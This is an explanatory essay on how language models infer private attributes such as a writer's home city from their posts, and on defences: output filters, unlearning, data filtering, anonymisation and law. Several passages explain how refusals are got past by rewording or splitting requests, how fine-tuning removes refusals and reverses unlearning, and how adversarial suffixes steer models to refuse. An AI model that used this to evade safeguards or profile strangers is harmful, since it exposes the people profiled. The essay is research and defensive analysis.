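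Undecidability also doesn't determine how often filters go wrong. Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks as few permitted ones as you like, but they don't show how to find it. Undecidability therefore rules out a general promise of perfection, but a filter could still be very good. It matters even less for attribute inference, because a sentence that names someone's home city isn't a program.

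The 2023 paper has another argument, which does hold for outputs of limited length. If the user and the model can agree on a code, any harmless sentence might stand for "Melbourne". A filter that sees only the output and doesn't know the code can't rule out a hidden meaning in any sentence, so it has to block everything or nothing. Even a model restricted to two permitted replies could reveal a secret through a series of yes-or-no answers, and ten answers are enough to distinguish about 1,000 cities.

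This argument assumes that the model reliably follows complicated instructions, which models in 2023 often didn't. It also covers only safeguards that examine text going in or out. Refusal training changes the model itself. The model has to work out the city before it can encode it, so it has a chance to decline, which an outside filter doesn't have.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion by considering computing time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that some models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. They hide a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that only the model has time to solve, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but conclude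 that safety has to depend on the model's own judgement.

Both arguments count in favour of refusal training over external filters. Neither helps with the moderator and the stalker, whose requests contain nothing hidden.

### Terry Gross's height

Database researchers faced the conflict between privacy and usefulness before language models existed. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can guarantee this.

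In her example, suppose the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height. The remark reveals relatively little by itself, and the database may not contain any record of Gross.

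The general proof constructs a similar remark for any useful database and any secret. Suppose the secret is 5 and a database is about to publish an unpredictable digit, which turns out to be 7. Someone who knows both adds them to get 12 and passes on only the last digit, 2. If every digit was equally likely to be published, the 2 alone reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who also reads the published 7 can recover the 5. Dwork's proof extracts nearly random digits from the database's useful answers to play the role of the 7, and it still works if the answers contain some noise.

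Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that the attacker in their proof is "arguably contrived", since someone has to give the attacker exactly the right hint. They still conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption can keep a message from an eavesdropper because only the intended reader has the key, but a database has no equivalent key because the honest analyst and the attacker are the same user asking the same questions.

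Dwork and Naor had to construct the remark about Gross to prove their theorem, but attribute inference by a language model normally works from hints that people have already written. The commuter's comment plays the same role as that remark, and the model supplies general knowledge as the database supplies the average height. Forum archives are full of similar comments that people posted for other reasons.

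The one important difference is that the theorem assumes only the database can supply the missing information. If an encyclopedia also printed the average height of Lithuanian women, closing the database would not protect Gross.

### Is an inference a breach?

Dwork replaced Dalenius's goal with an achievable one. Differential privacy guarantees only that taking part in a database adds little to a person's risk. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) illustrates the difference with a smoker called Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not her records were in the study, so by this definition the study didn't breach her privacy. It also helped her, because she joined a programme to quit smoking.

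The same reasoning came up in a dispute over the 2020 census, about a task very close to attribute inference. Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. They found the predictions as accurate with differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

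In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that the system should work this way. The prediction depends on how names, places and ethnicity are correlated in the population, and it changes if the person moves across the country. They wrote that to call it a breach "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

By this standard, placing the commuter in Melbourne isn't a breach either. A model trained with a strict differential privacy guarantee covering each person's writing would reveal almost nothing about whether the commuter's comments were in its training data. But it could learn from thousands of other people that Melbourne has hook turns, and it would still place the commuter there if someone pasted in the comment. Differential privacy is meant to preserve such general knowledge.

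Mireshghallah and Li take the opposite view and count the inference itself as a privacy violation. They cite a trend in April 2025 in which people gave ChatGPT photographs of dimly lit bars and random street corners, and it identified the places quickly and often correctly. If a stalker finds someone this way, the harm is no smaller because the model relied on general knowledge.

The two views address different questions. Differential privacy is for someone deciding whether to let an agency use their record, and it does guarantee that the record will make little difference. The commuter needs to know what a stranger could do with a comment, and no guarantee about the training data can settle that. The defence of inference as science is also more persuasive when the inference is drawn from a surname than from hundreds of posts. A prediction from a surname and an address is the same for everyone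 who shares them, while a profile drawn from years of someone's writing may fit only that person.

### Which database lessons still apply

Even a perfect limit on what a refusing model leaks wouldn't keep a private fact secret. The model withholds only its interpretation of a text the user already has, and other models have the general knowledge needed to interpret that text. A census office, by contrast, can protect a secret by withholding it because the office is usually the only source.

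The four salary totals and the trackers showed that a rule for judging each answer separately can fail even if it makes no mistakes, because answers can be combined. This applies fully to language models, where *kb* + *d* expresses the same point. But the combinations are harder to audit for a model. A payroll auditor could write each total as an equation about a known list of employees, while a provider has no list of the people its users might ask about and no equations for what a paragraph implies about them.

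Refusals can also reveal information, as they did with databases. Suppose a model answers "I can't tell" when a comment contains no clue to the writer's home city, and refuses when it finds one. Someone with ten thousand accounts to check could use the refusals to find the accounts that reveal a city, then give their comments to a more compliant model. The remedy for databases was to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. A model could likewise refuse every request for a stranger's home city, whether or not the text contains a clue, but it would turn away more honest users.

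Adding noise to answers is much less useful for inferences about one writer than for a census table. Noise works for the table because honest users want the total and don't need any one person's record. When the question is where one writer lives, honest users need that individual answer, so a wrong city misleads a historian as much as a stalker.

An attacker can also easily remove noise by repeating the question. If a model named the right city 40% of the time and otherwise chose at random from 1,000 cities, an attacker who asked 20 times would see the right city about eight times and hardly any other more than once. The model could prevent this by always giving the same wrong answer to the same question, but the attacker could compare that answer with another model's.

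A privacy budget for each person doesn't transfer to chatbots either. A statistical agency knows whose records it holds, so it can add up what its publications may reveal about any one person and stop at a chosen total. A chatbot provider sees only pasted text, often by someone using a pseudonym. To count every question about the commuter against one budget, it would have to recognise the commuter's writing across different forums and usernames, which is the re-identification it wants to prevent.

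## Can the ability itself be removed?

Users can get past refusals because the model can still make the inference it withholds. This suggests the stricter view that only a model unable to infer private facts is safe, because an attacker could not get those inferences from it by rewording or splitting the request.

Developers can keep knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or try to remove it afterwards by unlearning. Researchers have tested both methods on subjects such as dangerous biology, medicine and family trees. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to remove attribute inference itself, so it is unclear how far those results apply to it.

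### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that understood ordinary biology but knew little about biological weapons. They measured this with questions on harmless topics closely related to such weapons.

The researchers had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the main training data's documents and 9.36% of those in a smaller set for the final stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the smaller set and restored about half of them. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the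 remaining data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

On questions where the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. (The researchers had to discard many of the original multiple-choice questions, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%.)

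O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

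This is a strong result for the field, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would probably cost around $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the biology benchmark they used and its companion datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

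Filtering can also be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The word-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

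A newer experiment makes filtering look much less durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data of a billion-parameter model by removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. Retraining the model on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, was enough for it to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Their own method interrupts ordinary training every 50 steps for a step that deliberately makes the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the amount of text in the original training.

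The two results may be less contradictory than they look. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, which doesn't take long. Answering expert questions, as in the biology experiment, requires particular facts. The models also differed greatly in size. Still, a filter that seems durable on one measure may not be on another.

### Taking knowledge out afterwards

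Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss *L*, which is small when the model predicts a text well. The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the text to forget. To protect the model's other knowledge, a developer can combine the two aims and lower

*L*(retain) − *λL*(forget),

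where a larger *λ* means more forgetting and usually more damage. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity when it reads the text to forget, or use a form of preference training that treats the old answers as rejected ones.

Unlearning takes far less computing power than training a new model, but it is often easy to reverse. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 retraining steps of eight examples each restored nearly all the performance on dangerous biology that three unlearning methods had removed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery after retraining on a few relevant examples, though irrelevant ones didn't restore the knowledge.

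The retraining examples don't always have to concern the forgotten subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), examples about different people or things brought back the forgotten answers if they had the same format as the original text, while examples about the same people or things in another format did not. The model evidently still contained the answers, and retraining only restored its ability to give them. Much of what researchers call unlearning therefore seems to work like refusal training, by suppressing knowledge that remains in the model.

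Some newer methods are harder to reverse. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining models on a tenth of the text they had unlearned. The best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery than with an earlier method that removed the same amount of knowledge. These results show that quick reversal can be prevented, but not that the knowledge is permanently gone, since a determined attacker might retrain for longer or on more of the text.

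### Facts that follow from other facts

Even a model that has truly lost a fact may be able to work it out again. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that Mount Fuji has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can deduce that Mount Fuji is a volcano.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard that rules this out. Let *K* be everything the model knows, *U* the facts it has unlearned, and *R* a set of rules for deduction. The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* only if

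*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*),

where Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules.

Researchers tested deep unlearning, which means removing a fact along with enough related facts that the model can't deduce it. They used an invented community of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. One rule is that if Camila's husband is Xavier, and Xavier is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) To deeply unlearn a single relationship, a model may have to lose more than ten other facts. The researchers tried four unlearning methods on four models, removing one relationship at a time. No method removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% of the others. The best one lost 23% of the others on average.

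Wei and colleagues found the same problem with real facts. They applied unlearning to two models and used a third model to judge whether the target facts still followed from the information the first two retained. Counting these deductions lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases and by over 30% in more than half.

A developer could try to remove the supporting facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, did this with two recent open-weight models and facts about Harry Potter characters. They chose the 100 known facts with the most support, each of which followed from about 30 chains of other facts. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley must be siblings if Arthur is the father of both.

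Removing one link is enough to break a chain, so the researchers also tested a selective method. It assigns each fact a penalty for removal, which is higher when the model is more confident about the fact, and looks for the set of facts with the lowest total penalty that breaks every chain it has found. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B with gradient ascent.

| Facts unlearned | Forgetting score | Answers on nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning score |
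|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Target facts only | 55.2% | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 69.0% | 90.5% | 69.8% |

The perfect forgetting score isn't a success, because a chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. A model that can no longer answer such questions at all will therefore score 100%. The damage was uneven, since the same model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%.

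The results were much better for the other model, Qwen3.5-27B. With gradient ascent, removing all the supporting facts raised its forgetting score from 79.9% to 96.3%, left 70.7% of its answers on nearby facts unchanged, and hardly affected its reasoning. But the selective method became less effective with more targets. Qwen's forgetting score, averaged over five unlearning methods, fell from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200.

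### Hints scattered through the training data

Deduction is a problem for filtering too, because a filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could combine such clues during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between known cities and a place identified only by a number, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed place, so no single example revealed its location.

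The researchers then asked the model which city it was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason in writing. The model named the right city 56% of the time and could often pick out a typical food from there, although the training examples contained only distances and directions.

The test was easier than identifying a small town would be. The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which a model might guess anyway, and the model saw about 5,000 examples for each. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable on complicated problems and thought it unlikely to matter for safety in 2024's models. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, and today's models are much stronger.

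Later experiments have found related effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could then report that they were risk-takers. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century began to act as if it were living then. This is quite close to attribute inference, since the model inferred the period from a few words people used at the time.

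Models can also learn from small traces of information in ordinary training. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Similarly, a developer might delete every article about hook turns but leave enough complaints about Melbourne traffic for a model to connect hook turns with Melbourne.

### Why attribute inference is harder to remove

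In the unlearning experiments, researchers had a list of facts to remove from the model. There is no such list for attribute inference, because the model had no record of where the commuter lived. It infers this from the comment it has just received and general knowledge about driving in Melbourne.

A developer would therefore have to remove the general knowledge, of which hook turns are only a small part. Someone might also reveal that they live in Melbourne by mentioning a myki card, which people use to pay for public transport there, or a day off work for a horse race. The model would have to lose equivalent clues for every other city, along with the school systems, prices, slang and childhood television programmes that point to people's ages and incomes. If removing one invented family relationship can mean removing ten others, removing all this knowledge looks hopeless as a general way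 to block the inference.

Filtering has a similar difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as technical biology, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Much of the knowledge behind attribute inference is precise, but it is spread across almost everything people write. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. They could do this because viral genomes have labels and clear boundaries, unlike remarks that reveal, for example, how people in Leeds talk about their lunch.

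Removing the knowledge would also harm honest users. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan and colleagues argue that developers can't weaken the reasoning behind attribute inference without making their models less useful, so the people who write the text often have to protect their privacy themselves. They don't test this claim, but it fits the evidence that inference accuracy rises with model size and that the models best at inferring facts from photographs are also best at understanding pictures in general.

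That evidence doesn't prove that the abilities are inseparable. Medicine might also have seemed inseparable from the rest of science before the medical experiments. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing medicine in their largest model raised its loss on medical questions by 4.09, compared with 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects. The side effects were larger for biology, which is closer to medicine, and everyday knowledge of places and customs is closely related to many things people want from a chatbot, including travel advice, translation and help with a novel.

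Making models weaker at everything wouldn't work either, unless they became very weak. In 2023, the smallest Llama 2 model was right about half the time on the Reddit profiles, and even logistic regression can predict some traits from comments.

It might be more realistic to filter only very local details out of the training data, such as which bus stops outside which school, while keeping broader knowledge, such as the fact that Melbourne has hook turns. Without the local details, a model might be able to name someone's city but not their street, and few honest users need it to recall such details from memory. They would also be easier to filter than broader knowledge because they are precise and each appears in few documents, but nobody seems to have tried this.

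An attacker could still supply the missing details. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions along with scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the models did well. A safeguard that scrambled the models' internal activity on the subject prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

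For attribute inference, the attacker always supplies the target's own writing, and a model with a search tool can look up any missing information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could search for easily found information without the model. That is reassuring when the attacker has one target, but a model with a search tool can also look up every local bus route needed to profile ten thousand accounts, which is too much for a person to do by hand.

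### What survives when anyone can download the model

The case for removing abilities is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, suspend accounts and update its safeguards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that if a customer's fine-tuning brings back unlearned knowledge, the company can apply the unlearning again with little computation. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of this and can't recall the copies.

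Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safety training and other methods applied after the main training have tended not to last more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore mainly restrain people who use it unmodified, and one person can remove the refusals and share the modified model with everyone else.

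The table compares how well each limit holds before and after release.

| Limit | Company runs the model | Attacker has the weights and retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Rewording or splitting requests often gets past it | Disappears quickly |
| Monitoring | Catches some misuse, often late | Doesn't apply |
| Unlearning | Company can repeat it if fine-tuning undoes it | Often reversed within a few hundred steps, though some newer methods resist light retraining |
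| Filtering | Holds unless someone supplies the missing information | Usually lasts longer, but results vary widely |

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six to twelve months, according to O'Brien and colleagues, who rely on estimates from 2024. That delay could give governments and companies time to prepare for a new and dangerous skill, but it helps little with attribute inference, because open-weight models such as Llama 3 are already good at it.

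Filtering would also be easier to reverse for attribute inference than for biology. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology needs specialist text that is expensive to collect and check, but they could restore its knowledge of Melbourne with guidebooks, local news and the city's forums. They might not even need to, because older models trained without such filtering would still be available to download.

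## What can be limited outside the model?

An attacker who can download a capable model can avoid any company's refusals. But they still need text to analyse and a way to collect it, and if they run a business, they also need a legal right to use what they infer. Limits on the text, on access to it and on the legal use of inferences can therefore work even when the model can make those inferences and doesn't refuse.

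### Rewriting text until the guesses fail

People can change what they write before they post it. The commercial anonymiser in the 2023 Reddit study did this badly because it removed names and numbers but left clues such as "hook turn". *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with two language models working against each other, a method called adversarial anonymisation.

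One model plays the attacker. It guesses each attribute and explains which parts of the text led to the guess. The other model uses those guesses to rewrite the revealing parts, usually in more general terms. The first model then sees only the new version and tries again. If *t*ᵢ is the text after *i* rounds and *A*ᵢ is the set of guesses about it, the next version is

*t*ᵢ₊₁ = *M*(*t*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ),

where *M* is the rewriting model. The process ends when the attacker can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds. For the commuter, the first round might change "waiting for a hook turn" to "waiting to turn". The second might catch a subtler clue, such as a remark about trams, that the attacker hadn't needed the first time.

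On 426 of the real Reddit profiles, GPT-4's accuracy as an attacker was 86.7% before any changes and 66.3% after the commercial anonymiser. Adversarial anonymisation cut that accuracy to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without seeing the guesses, five rounds protected people less than two rounds with the guesses.

The rewritten text was also easier to read, because the commercial tool replaces words with asterisks. Fifty people rated samples of both from 0 to 1 on how usable they were in an online conversation. The models' versions scored 0.93, compared with 0.37 for the commercial tool's.

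Some of the remaining accuracy comes from stereotypes rather than from clues that the rewriting missed. GPT-4 sometimes guessed, for example, that someone who wrote about lipstick was a woman. Location shows more clearly what the rewriting can hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still infer 46.1% of the countries but only 1.3% of the cities. If the rewriting hid Melbourne but not Australia, the commuter could be any of about five times as many people, and someone from a small town would gain far more privacy.

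GPT-4 was both the anonymiser and the final attacker in these tests, so the results may not hold against a stronger attacker. Staab and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no guarantee.

Refusal training can interfere with this defence, because the first step is to ask a model what it can infer about the writer. Writers whose model refuses could use an open-weight one instead. Llama 3.1 70B did nearly as well as GPT-4, and running it locally avoids sending a private draft to a company.

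### A suffix that makes the model refuse

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan and colleagues tried to make the rewriting more precise. They used a small model's attention, a measure of how much weight it gives each word, to find the words that mattered most to a guess. They then gave the rewriting model a list of these words and a step-by-step account of the attacker's reasoning. On SynthPAI, the public set of invented forum users, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9%, while the 2024 method cut it to 41.9%. On another set of synthetic comments, the two methods did about equally well when GPT-4o did the rewriting.

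Even precise rewriting can remove what made a comment worth reading. In one example, a James Bond fan remembers imagining himself, "a bloke in Montreal", in Sean Connery's roles. In the rewritten version, he is "a person in a city" with a soft spot for "timeless movies". The rewriting did hide his sex, since the model then guessed that the writer was a woman.

Yan and colleagues also added a suffix, a short string at the end of the comment that makes a model decline to answer. A program finds it by trial and error. Starting from a hand-written phrase, it swaps a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with "I" and continue with a word of refusal. The score for a suffix *s* is

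*J*(*s*) = log *p*("I") + *β* log *p*("cannot" or "apologize", after "I"),

where the probabilities are those the model gives when the comment ends in *s*, and *β* sets how much the second word counts.

Rewriting the text and adding a suffix together cut the inference accuracy of four open-weight models from around 50% to below 5%, and sometimes to zero. This is lower than random guessing would give, because a refusal counts as a failed inference. An attacker who guessed at random after every refusal would still be right about 13% to 16% of the time.

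How well the suffix works depends heavily on which model the attacker uses. Tuning it requires the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so Yan and colleagues tuned suffixes only for open-weight models and relied on rewriting alone against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A suffix tuned on three Llama models also worked on two other Llama models, where accuracy was 6.9% and 0%, but these were closely related to the original three. Qwen2.5, which follows instructions more persistently, could begin with a refusal and then answer. For that model, they tuned a suffix to produce a wrong answer instead, which cut accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. The wrong answer hides the truth about the writer, but the attacker may believe it and act on it.

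The suffix also protects the user only if the attacker leaves it in place. It is added to the comment without changing the user's own words, so deleting it restores the original. Yan and colleagues tested two ways of removing it on two models. In three of the four tests, accuracy rose again to between 24% and 34%, and in the other it stayed below 1%. Removing every trace of the suffix should return accuracy to the original 54% to 57%.

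In effect, the suffix lets the writer trigger a refusal instead of the developer, and it has the same weakness as refusal training. Rewriting the text is more durable because it removes some of the evidence.

### Anonymising against an agent that can search

An attacker with web access can identify someone from details that reveal little about their age or income but match a page about them. Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested defences against such attacks in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They took the 53 of Anthropic's 1,250 published interviews from which an agent had picked out a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They anonymised these interviews in several ways and had agents running three newer models try to re-identify the speakers.

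The table shows how many of the 53 each agent identified. The last column shows the percentage of useful information that remained, measured by whether another model could still connect facts about the speaker's background with what they had said.

| Anonymisation | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard redaction of names, dates and similar details | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
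| One rewrite by a model with a brief instruction | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation (Staab and colleagues) | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| New method with an open-weight model (Li and colleagues) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Rewriting with strong differential privacy (ε = 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Standard redaction kept nearly all the information but left about half to three-quarters of these speakers identifiable. The differentially private method, which randomly replaces words, protected everyone by destroying the content. With weaker settings, it kept up to 59.3% of the information, but the agents identified four to ten people.

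The new method did better than adversarial anonymisation, which tries to hide eight standard attributes, because a scientist may be identifiable from other details, such as an unusual combination of projects. Li and colleagues first have a model with web search work out which details could identify the particular speaker. Their program then masks the risky passages, generates several sets of replacements, and chooses the set that reveals least, breaking ties in favour of the set that keeps the most information. When they limited a GPT-4.1 version of the method to the eight attributes, the agents identified between 8 and 14 people, about as many as with adversarial anonymisation.

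None of the three models refused any of the 2,862 attacks, so refusal training did not protect these speakers, at least against the researchers' wording.

The results are somewhat uncertain because the researchers checked the identities by hand, without confirmation from the participants. They also say this kind of protection is hard to make future-proof. Even with their best versions, GPT-5.4-mini identified six or seven people, and a later model may find more in the same text.

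### How well people judge the risk themselves

These tools help only people who realise they need them. In the survey behind *Beyond PII*, each of 240 American adults read four short comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes. In 48% of cases, they recognised the attribute that a model could infer, compared with the 40% expected from random answers. Only 8% of participants got it right for all four comments, and 14% got it wrong for all four. The participants knew they were looking for privacy risks, so people posting an ordinary comment would presumably notice fewer.

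Even after learning which attribute a model could infer from a comment, participants who tried to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference succeeded only 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information and one attempt, succeeded 50% of the time.

People most often reworded the sentence and left the clue in it. One comment pointed to a taxi driver because its writer mentioned driving people around, and a participant changed this to giving them rides. Making a detail more general worked better, as when someone replaced "MBA" with "my degree". In a sample of the rewrites, paraphrasing succeeded about 37% of the time and generalising about 67%. (The researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so only the difference between strategies is meaningful.)

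A website could run the check automatically before each post appears, so users wouldn't have to spot the risk. Staab and colleagues report that one round with GPT-4 cost under 3.5 cents per comment. At that price, three rounds on a million comments a day would cost up to about $100,000 daily, although open-weight models can be much cheaper. Users might still reject the suggestions. More than a quarter of the survey's participants weren't at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw.

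### Making text harder to collect

Websites can also limit how much text anyone can gather. Lermen and colleagues suggest measures such as rate limits and restrictions on bulk exports but didn't test them, and nobody seems to have measured how much these reduce profiling. Their likely effect depends on how many people are targeted.

Suppose a forum lets each account open 1,000 pages a day, and a typical user's history fills ten pages. Collecting the histories of 10,000 users would take one account 100 days. An attacker with 100 accounts could do it in a day, so the limit works only if the forum can tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker. The limit wouldn't stop a stalker interested in one person, who needs only ten pages.

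Rate limits have an advantage over refusals against bulk profiling because an attacker may need to get round a refusal only once, while a rate limit adds a delay for each new target. A rate limit also applies whichever model the attacker plans to use.

Limits on bulk access to posts mostly affect people who weren't profiling anyone, such as researchers, archivists and the makers of moderation tools, who all need to read a lot of posts. When Reddit began charging for large-scale programmatic access in 2023, largely for commercial reasons, several popular independent apps shut down. Companies that could afford the fees, which may include some that profile people, were probably affected less.

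The usual alternative to publishing research data is controlled release, in which approved researchers agree to conditions and often must work on a secure system. If Anthropic had released its interviews this way, an outsider could not simply have downloaded them and given them to an agent. But approval takes time, researchers without a well-known institution may not get it, and outsiders find it harder to check published results.

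Withholding data can also lead other researchers to collect more. Staab and colleagues kept their labelled Reddit profiles private to protect the users. Yan and colleagues wanted to test their defence on real people, so they collected and labelled a new set of Reddit posts. The decision to withhold the profiles protected the first group of users, but researchers then inferred personal details about a second group. A controlled release could have avoided some duplication.

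### Text that is already public

The strongest objection to limits on text and access is that they come too late for everything people have already posted. Staab and colleagues note that the comments in their dataset were already in several large public collections of Reddit posts. If one of those users deleted a comment now, the copies would remain. A new rate limit at Reddit wouldn't affect anyone who had already downloaded a collection.

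Old text can also become more revealing as models improve. Even if the commuter used the best anonymiser available in 2024, a model from 2028 might infer more from the same comment, and the commuter can't anonymise existing copies again. Posting under a new name may not help either, since Lermen and colleagues could often link posts the same person had written a year or more apart.

The objection is weaker for facts that change. A 2014 complaint about a Melbourne intersection is poor evidence of where its writer lives now, and jobs, incomes and relationships change too. New posts keep a profile current, so protecting them still has some value. But a person's birthplace and year of birth don't change, and neither does most people's ethnicity. Once the evidence for these is public, only limits on how people use it can help.

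### Inferred facts in European law

European data protection law can apply to an inference even when the text behind it is public. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis to process any personal data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The regulation also forbids processing special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

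In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules also cover information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but comparing it with the official's own name can reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the court held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data.

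This supports KC and colleagues' argument about inferences that reveal someone's health. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company therefore can't defend a profile of someone's religion by pointing out that its model often guesses wrong.

The commuter gets less protection, because home city, age, income and occupation aren't special categories of data. A company that infers them still needs a legal basis, but it can argue legitimate interest. The court's reasoning could also make the strict rules too broad. Surnames can suggest ethnic origin, and a capable model can deduce something sensitive from much ordinary writing. If all such text counts as sensitive data, the strict rules will cover more text as models improve, and authorities could enforce them against only a small fraction of those who process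 it.

### What the digital omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the digital omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament agrees on its own position. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, analysed over 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament proposed to the parts on data protection and online tracking. The existing law therefore still applied in late 2026.

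The European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. This could have left pseudonymous posts with much less protection. A company holding thousands of posts under usernames might have argued that the GDPR didn't apply, as long as it couldn't identify the writers itself. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this change and kept the current definition.

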